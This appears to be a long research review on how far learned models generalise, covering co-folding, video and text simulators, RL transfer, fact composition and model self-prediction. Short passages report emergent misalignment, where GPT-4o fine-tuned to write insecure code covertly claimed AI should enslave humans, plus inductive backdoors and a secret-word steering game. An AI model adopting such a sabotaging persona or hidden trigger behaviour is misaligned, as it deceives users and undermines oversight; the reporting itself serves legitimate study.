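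In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered binding sites to see whether the models' predictions would change. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made three versions of CDK2, each with different replacements for the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, and gave the new sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

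| Amino acids in the binding site | ATP bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61% | all place ATP correctly |
| All replaced with glycine, the smallest | 42% | all keep ATP in much the same position |
| All replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0% | two keep ATP entirely in the site, two move it partly |
| Each replaced with a very different one | 0% | ATP stays in the site |

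The glycine result is not clear evidence of failure because ATP often stays bound in the simulation too, though Masters and colleagues treat it as such. The last two rows are much stronger evidence, since some of those predictions put protein and ligand atoms in the same place.

The pattern extended beyond CDK2. In a test of AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes, 78% of its high-confidence predictions were correct with the original binding sites. After the binding sites were changed, 42% to 52% still had the ligand in its original position.

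Changing the ligand gave more mixed results. Glucose binds to one enzyme mainly through hydrogen bonds, and adding methyl groups blocks these bonds one by one. In simulation, the bound share fell from 91% to 81% after one methyl group and to 6% after two. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out of its pocket gradually. Chai-1 moved it out completely after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but according to their own simulation, the sugar left too early.

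Part of the problem lies in the inputs. Most co-folding models search databases for related proteins and use their sequences and structures as a guide. A protein with 11 altered amino acids still resembles the same relatives, so the search probably returns the same results and the model receives almost the same information as before. However, the input also included the altered sequence, so the model did have evidence of the change.

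Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues tested four models on 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after the models' training data ended, and concluded that the models largely memorise ligand positions (*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, 2026). *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, is no better than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how strongly disruptive mutations deform a protein. Boltz-2's ability to identify molecules that bind also varies greatly between proteins, and *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* (2026) links its successes to similarity between those molecules and its training data.

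### Generated video

Video models can produce scenes that look physically correct. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) notes that Google's Veo 3, when asked for a basketball bouncing downstairs, can generate a ball that falls, bounces and deforms realistically. Showing that such a model has learned mechanics is much harder.

A test prompt may give away the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model asked for an apple falling from a tree may draw a falling apple because the text mentions one. The scoring can also be coarse. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five laws it respects, including that objects do not float, pass through each other or move without a force. A ball that fell with half the normal acceleration could get all five points.

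The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. That is a reasonable reading, but tests of these models cannot separate interpolation from extrapolation unless the testers know what the training videos contained, and the companies behind the leading models do not publish this.

### Simulated homes and shops

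Language models can also serve as simulators. In *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives a description of a situation and an agent's action, such as opening a drawer, and predicts the text that the environment would return. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on records of GPT-4o acting in four environments and on a public dataset for a fifth, in which the agent calls software tools.

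They counted a single prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the real response. For longer sequences, they let an agent carry out a task inside the simulator and then replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. In the shopping environment, GPT-4o succeeded 29.4% of the time when working directly, and its replayed actions succeeded 16.5% of the time, a ratio of 0.56.

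| Environment | Exact match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Exact match, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The ratios are averages over seven agents. Shopping is the hardest of the four because the simulator has to invent search results. When it started from real results instead, GPT-4o's ratio rose to nearly 1.

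The household simulator also worked in rooms with new layouts and in new types of room, where agents succeeded about as often as in the real environment. It received a full description of each room at the start, so it did not have to infer where anything was. Its success was a case of recombination, because it applied familiar rules, such as what happens when someone opens a drawer, to new arrangements of objects. The tests never changed the rules, so they do not show whether a simulator could predict what would happen in, for example, a kitchen where water boils at 60°C.

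A simulator's fidelity depends on which behaviour its training data cover. GPT-4o's records contain mostly sensible actions, and the simulators were less reliable for weaker agents that did odd things. Li and colleagues therefore compared a science simulator trained on 4,000 records from GPT-4o with one trained on 1,000 records from each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, the ratio rose from 0.49 with the first simulator to 0.81 with the second.

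The overall benefit is less certain than this suggests. Across the four agents that contributed no training data, the average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but the success rate of their replayed actions rose only from 33.3% to 33.7%. Most of the rise in the ratio came from GPT-4o-mini, which succeeded so rarely that a few tasks can change its ratio substantially. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.82.

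The simulators did help agents. In the shopping environment, a purchase ends the task, so the researchers let agents test a purchase in the simulator first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. Stronger agents gained less; GPT-5's rate rose from 51.0% to 53.3%. Simulated records were also about as useful as real ones for training an agent on science tasks. In the conference version of the study, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a 15% gain on those tasks when an agent learned to predict the environment before reinforcement learning.

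### Why some recombinations work

| System | New element in the test | Type of generalisation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FourCastNet | cyclones stronger than any in training | extrapolation | failure |
| FourCastNet | strong cyclones in an ocean basin where training had none | recombination | partial success |
| GraphCast | record rain for Dubai | recombination | success |
| Pangu-Weather | artificial disturbances | recombination | qualitative success |
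| Co-folding models | familiar proteins with altered binding sites | recombination | frequent failure |
| Fine-tuned language models | new rooms and layouts | recombination | success |

The difference between weather and molecular models probably arises because the relevant factors vary more independently in weather data. Storms of many strengths occur in many places, so a weather model can learn that the physics of a storm is much the same everywhere. Databases of protein structures contain many complexes of CDK2-like proteins with ATP-like ligands, but few, if any, examples of such a protein whose binding site no longer works. A model can therefore do well by recognising the protein and ignoring its individual contacts with the ligand. The data behind Kepler's third law have the same weakness, since every planet in them orbits the Sun.

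Which of the three categories a case falls into also depends on how it is described. The Dubai storm required extrapolation when compared with local rainfall, but only recombination when compared with storms across the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues suggest that it may even have been interpolation for the network, if its internal representation places similar storms from different regions close together. Such a representation would be part of the way to a world model, because it would group storms by what causes them instead of by location.

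Only the cyclone experiment clearly required extrapolation no matter how the case is described, and it used one fairly old model. Sun and colleagues expect newer weather models to fail in the same way because those models learn by the same basic method. Testing this would mean retraining them from scratch without the strong storms, which is expensive.

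## Transfer between domains and the combination of separate knowledge

Pretraining covers almost every subject, so in principle a language model could use what it learns about one subject to do better in another. Researchers test for transfer by training a model in one domain and measuring how its performance changes in others. They test for integration by training a model on separate skills or facts and then asking questions that require several of them at once.

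### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Most recent transfer experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, describe the usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
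2. The checker gives each answer a reward R, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, A = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore only strengthen what the model already does at least sometimes.

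### Maths, code and other subjects

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled a collection of problems called Guru and trained two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Maths, code and science scores rose even when the training came from another domain. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) improved little unless the training came from the same domain. Even in maths and code, the gains from other domains were mostly on the easier tests.

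*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Training domain | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

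Logic training improved maths scores almost as much as maths training did. On the science test, GPQA, the model's score rose from about 10% to 19.6% after maths training and to 21.5% after logic training. All three scores are below the 25% that guessing would earn, since each question has four options. The model presumably started so low because it often failed to give an answer in the required form, so much of the apparent transfer to science may consist of learning to do that.

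In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model that could already follow instructions, on computer-generated problems. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on algebra or logic barely improved its game scores. Its score on ARC, a test of finding the rule behind patterns of coloured squares, fell by about two points after training on algebra or games. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points, although the model made little progress at the games themselves. It probably learned a general habit of working through problems that carried over to algebra.

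Maths training can also harm performance in other domains. When Li, Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on general maths problems, its average puzzle score rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, but its average coding score fell from 67.5% to 60.6%. Training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, cut the coding average to 29.6%. The two coding scores moved in opposite directions after training on general maths problems, with one rising from 70.1% to 82.0% and the other falling from 64.8% to 39.2%.

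The puzzle gains are similarly uneven. Most of them came from logic-grid puzzles, on which the base model had scored 0.3%. A version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions started at 31.5% on these puzzles, and maths training slightly lowered its score. But the same training raised its score on knights-and-knaves puzzles, which ask who is lying, from 10.1% to 25.0%. So format probably doesn't explain all of the transfer.

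Maths training transferred better to other domains in a newer model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3.5-4B and calculated a guaranteed score, which its true accuracy exceeds with 95% confidence. After maths training, the guaranteed score was higher than the untrained model's accuracy in programming, database queries and general knowledge, with a difference of 25.9 points in general knowledge. Training on one of these three domains raised the guaranteed maths score by 4.1 points, while training on the other two lowered it by up to 4.0. For a test of this size, the study's formula puts the guaranteed score about 2.4 points below the measured accuracy, so the real losses were probably small.

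The results are worse for models that start out with more training. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 public models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their training domains. Training on maths improved results in code, and vice versa, but neither improved results in law, finance or medicine. Hu and colleagues then trained one small model on maths alone, and its accuracy rose by 3.1 points in maths and fell by 1.8 points elsewhere.

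Differences in the models' earlier training probably explain much of the disagreement. A base model has only learned to continue text, so almost any training with checked answers can teach it to work step by step and state a final answer. The small model in Hu and colleagues' experiment had already learned this from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, so fewer easy gains remained. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest current models may behave differently.

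### New abilities or old ones?

Cheng and colleagues suspect that models improve so easily at maths, code and science from training in other domains because they saw a great deal of these subjects in pretraining. If this is right, training on logic helps a model use the maths it learned in pretraining rather than teaching it new maths.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, allowing many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but their base models overtook them as k rose. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128.

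An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 2% | 2% | 2% | 92% |
| Trained | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Training made the model far more useful, but the trained model solves fewer problems in total. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' scores. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it solved on an easier test, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2026 study, gives a similar result for a smaller model. It found 29 problems that the model solved only after training, but the base model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts.

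The changes from training can also be very small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

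However, a few tokens can redirect a whole solution. With the substitutions, the base model's solutions were nearly twice as long. Accuracy was 18.4% with the trained model's tokens, but only 14.7% when the researchers used the base model's own first choice at the same positions. The trained model had therefore learned something about which tokens to choose at these positions, even if the base model could produce the rest of the solution.

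Zhu and colleagues' experiment is another reason to think that much of the ability was already in the model before the maths training. They compressed the result of that training into 7,726 bits, less than one kilobyte, and the compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the full versions' performance across the four domains. A kilobyte is too small to hold much new mathematics, though it can hold instructions for using existing knowledge differently.

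A more extreme test is to reward answers at random, so that the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), such training still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain to test questions in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the questions, while a Llama model could do so for only 3.8%.

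Memorised questions can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated problems. They trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its development. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Once the model had begun a further stage of training on selected, task-focused data, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains. Two versions that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so a model's current score can be a poor guide to how much it will improve with training.

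The largest gains from random rewards were partly luck. In one experiment, a version of the model rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain was 4.5 points.

These results don't prove that reinforcement learning can't create new abilities, because nobody knows exactly what data the Qwen models were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. The pretraining problems took two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of this length raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, also raised pass@128, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

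They then tested transfer to a new setting with the same underlying arithmetic, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when the new setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. This is the clearest evidence on the dispute because the researchers controlled everything the models had seen. The models needed some earlier exposure to the setting, but could then learn to solve much longer problems than that exposure had included.

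Part of the dispute is about what should count as new. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 60% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so even 128 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the chance rises to about 12%. The model hasn't learned any new step, but it can now solve problems that were practically out of reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in roughly this way.

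### Narrow training with broad effects

Training in one domain can also change a model's behaviour far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

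The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model apparently learned what sort of assistant would sabotage a user's code.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) later identified part of the mechanism, a direction in the internal activity of one misaligned model. Removing this direction reduced misalignment in that model and in others, including some that had become misaligned after training on different harmful data. Training on bad medical advice and training on risky financial advice can therefore affect the same representation.

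This is good evidence that the models share some representations across domains. However, the shared representations here are closer to a character than to a body of knowledge. An actor playing a villain will behave badly in every scene, but the role does not help the actor combine facts about medicine with facts about finance.

### A general factor across benchmarks

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor. Language models show the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation between models on standard benchmarks.

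A more recent analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), also found one dominant dimension. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on a second dimension because they were better at working as agents and weaker at vision and maths than their general level would predict.

A general factor doesn't show that a model uses one general ability. Suppose three models each keep separate look-up tables for history, chemistry and law, with 1,000 entries per table in the small model, 2,000 in the medium one and 3,000 in the large one. Their scores in the three subjects will rise together, even though no table helps with another subject. Real models also differ in size and amount of training data, which could produce much of the correlation.

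Transfer experiments are more informative because they change one ability and measure the others. If a single ability produced all the scores, improving it through maths training should raise them all. Hu and colleagues' results in law, finance and medicine are hard to reconcile with that prediction.

### Combining skills

A model that has learned two skills separately may still fail when a task requires both. He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations on lists and other data structures. A simple task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task requires several insertions and deletions, each applied to the previous result.

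Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations often improved its performance on them but hardly helped with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training it on sequences improved both. Two other models showed the same asymmetry. The difference was greatest for tasks that split a list into parts, process them separately and then merge the results. All versions of the model were nearly perfect on the individual steps, but the version trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the full task as the lists grew longer.

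He and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by compounding errors. A model with 95% accuracy per step gets ten steps in a row right only 60% of the time. A model trained on single operations also has no practice in continuing from its own intermediate results.

In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two maths skills separately did well on each but had limited success combining them. Practice at combining skills, however, carries over to longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on separate problems. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) similarly found that models trained on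 Countdown puzzles reused parts of their solutions in larger ones.

### Combining facts from separate documents

Suppose one document says that Ada Quill is married to Tom Barrow, and another says that Tom Barrow was born in Lima. Answering "Where was Ada Quill's spouse born?" requires first finding her spouse and then his birthplace.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models learned the individual facts and could usually answer questions that required combining two of them if they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. They succeeded without written reasoning if both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

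A likely reason is the order of a transformer's layers. To answer immediately, the network must retrieve "Tom Barrow" in an early layer and his birthplace in a later one. If training has stored the birthplace only in early layers, the network has passed those layers by the time it retrieves the name. Writing the name down solves this problem because the name becomes part of the input and goes through every layer.

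Models do sometimes combine separate facts. In a 2025 revision of the study, Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine an invented fact with one they already knew from pretraining. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested models on real facts, using questions whose answers the models were unlikely to have seen directly. When the best models knew both facts, they combined them about 80% of the time if the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent models could answer many two-step questions about real facts, and some three-step ones, without writing out any intermediate steps.

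These later results show progress, but they don't repeat the strictest test, which used invented facts. Real facts appear in many documents, often near each other, whereas the researchers controlled whether each pair of invented facts appeared together.

A model may even fail to use a single fact in both directions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

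The models could easily reverse a statement that was in the prompt, so the problem was how they had stored the fact, not whether they understood the relation. Learning to predict the title after the name strengthens the association from name to title, and nothing in the training requires the reverse association. A different training task can reduce the problem. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. Given a line of a poem, it could produce the line before nearly as well as the line after, and it did better than GPT-4o at producing the line before.

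### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

Models sometimes combine information from separate documents surprisingly well. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each gave one distance between a known city and an unnamed one, which they called "City 50337". A single distance only places the unnamed city somewhere on a circle around the known one. Two such circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance is needed to tell which is correct.

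After this training, the models could often identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people there commonly eat, without writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, they worked out the bias of a coin from individual tosses and the definition of a function from individual inputs and outputs. Models can also describe behaviours that their fine-tuning examples illustrated but did not describe. However, the inferences were unreliable, especially for the smaller model and for complicated structures.

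Models can do this but can't connect Ada Quill to Lima, probably because training combines the facts in the first case, while the model has to combine them itself in the second. Training on each distance changes the model's representation of City 50337, and making it similar to the representation of Paris reduces the error on all the documents at once. In the Quill case, the model can learn each document perfectly well without connecting it to the other, so it has to make the connection when someone asks the question.

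A later analysis supports this account. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning in several such experiments had roughly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity, which pushed the model towards a concept it already had. This works well if the hidden fact corresponds to a familiar concept such as Paris, but it would be much less useful for discovering something the model has no concept for.

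The same mechanism can produce odd generalisations. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on outdated bird names. The model then behaved in unrelated conversations as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by citing the telegraph as a recent invention. The training data fitted both a 19th-century setting and the much narrower rule of using old names for birds, and the model's inductive bias favoured the broader explanation.

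### Do different models converge?

If the world has one structure, models that predict different kinds of data from it might develop similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) call this *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog is running on the beach" have the same cause, so a good vision model and a good language model should both learn which causes resemble each other.

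Huh and colleagues measured this using photographs with captions. For each pair, they found the photograph's nearest neighbours in the vision model's representation and the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model's representation, then counted how many matched. If two of ten neighbours match, the score is 0.2. Among 1,000 items, chance would give about 0.01. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether this means strong agreement with some noise or large remaining differences.

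Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common measures of similarity between models' representations rise because networks become wider or deeper. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but similarity in which items are close neighbours remained, even between vision and language models. So different models seem to represent a dog as more like a wolf than like a teapot, but there is much less evidence that they represent the world as a whole in the same way.

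Even perfect agreement between two models' representations would not show that a model can combine separate pieces of knowledge. A vision model and a language model could arrange every city identically, and neither could answer a question that required information only the other had. Sharing a representation within one model isn't enough either. A model that has read both documents about Tom Barrow presumably represents his name similarly each time, but it may still be unable to say where Ada Quill's spouse was born.

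## Whether models can predict their own behaviour

A world model covers whatever shapes the data a system learns to predict, which usually doesn't include the system itself. The atmosphere behaves the same whether or not anyone runs FourCastNet, so even a perfect weather model does not need to represent itself. Language models are a less obvious case because they learn from a great deal of text about AI, but most of that text predates the model and describes earlier systems or AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that neither pretraining nor later training on people's preferences rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

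A model may still answer questions about itself correctly. If asked how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user insisted the answer was wrong, it could reach the right figure in several ways.

| Route | Example |
| --- | --- |
| General knowledge | AI assistants often give in to users, so this one probably does too. |
| Cues in the question | The disputed answer is about an obscure point of law, where giving in is more likely. |
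| Stored facts | The model's fine-tuning data included its measured rate. |
| Running the task | The model works out what it would reply to the user and reports the result. |
| Other privileged access | The model has some further information about itself that outsiders cannot get from its inputs or the public record. |

An outsider can also use general knowledge, cues and recorded facts to predict what a model will do. But running the task depends on the model's own connection strengths, so it counts as a form of privileged access, though it does not require the model to represent anything about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) notes that some philosophers think people often answer questions about their own minds this way. For example, when asked whether you believe it will rain, you think about the weather rather than your beliefs.

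### Confidence

Much of the early work was about confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested how well Anthropic's models of the time could estimate their chance of being right. Such estimates are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that 70% of the answers with an estimate of 70% are correct. But a model that gets 60% of questions right and gives an estimate of 60% for every one is perfectly calibrated, even though its estimates don't separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. AUROC measures this separation. It is the chance that a random question the model gets right has a higher estimate than a random one it gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

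In the main experiment, a 52-billion-parameter model answered each trivia question 30 times. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict from the question alone what share of its answers would be correct. The table gives the AUROC on new questions.

| Test | Fine-tuned on trivia | Fine-tuned on trivia, arithmetic, stories and programming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
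| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The ability carried over to new tasks, but often weakly, and the model's estimates on those tasks were badly calibrated. The estimates did change sensibly when the model was given extra information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model put its chance of answering correctly at 18%. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the fine-tuning had included no questions with articles attached.

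A model's estimates of whether it can answer a question could come from judging how hard the question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two models with the same architecture and different pretraining data, using questions that only one of them got right. Each model's estimates averaged 0.46 to 0.48 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on those only the other got right, so they contained a little information about the particular model.

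More recent models are often overconfident about practical work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models including Llama and GPT versions estimated their chance of success on 1,140 Python tasks before trying them. All of them overestimated it, though most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't better than chance. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made afterwards, even though the agent had more information by then. Agents gave the best-calibrated estimates when they were told to look for bugs.

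### Comparing a model with an outsider

Binder and colleagues (2024) extended the question from confidence to behaviour in general. They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, and fine-tuned other models on the same facts about those models. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. Because both groups had learned from the same evidence, Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has privileged access to facts about itself.

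However, the outsider may be too different from the model it is predicting. Suppose model A tends to choose the noun "river" and model B tends to choose "stone". If both are asked which noun A would choose, and each gives the noun it would choose itself, A will be right and B wrong, even though A has not introspected. To address this, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared each model with another that has almost the same internal knowledge. It found no sign of introspection beyond what that similarity explains.

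*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which mainly studies whether models can detect changes to their internal activity, offers a reasonable compromise. Models predict themselves better than other models can, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but this does not show that they are aware of how they process information. Singh and colleagues similarly note that a model could get Binder and colleagues' results by simulating its own response.

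Later studies disagree about whether the advantage exists. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model was trained on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. Training greatly improved the predictions, but each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did.

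*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports evidence to the contrary. It measured how much an explanation of a target model's answer helps a separate model predict the target's behaviour. The target's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the target's access to its written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which produce no such reasoning, also showed it. But the other models all came from different families than the target, so the objection about similarity still applies.

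### Describing a learned behaviour

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) showed that models can describe a behaviour that their fine-tuning examples illustrated but never described, an ability called behavioural self-awareness. One such behaviour was preferring a large but risky reward to a smaller, certain one.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a model that produces behavioural self-awareness. They used low-rank adapters, which leave the original connection strengths alone and add a correction built from fewer numbers. For example, if a layer's connection strengths form a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. A rank-1 correction to that matrix is a column of 4,000 numbers multiplied by a row of 4,000, so training sets only 8,000 numbers.

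The experiments used Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5-Coder models and tested three behaviours: making risky choices, writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model steers someone into saying a secret word and afterwards answers questions about what the word was. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models' answers about themselves matched the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Rank-32 adapters in every layer | Rank-1 adapter in one layer | One added list of numbers |
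| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

For the last column, the researchers added a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activity and left its connection strengths unchanged. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* had already used similar vectors to produce both risky choices and the matching self-description.

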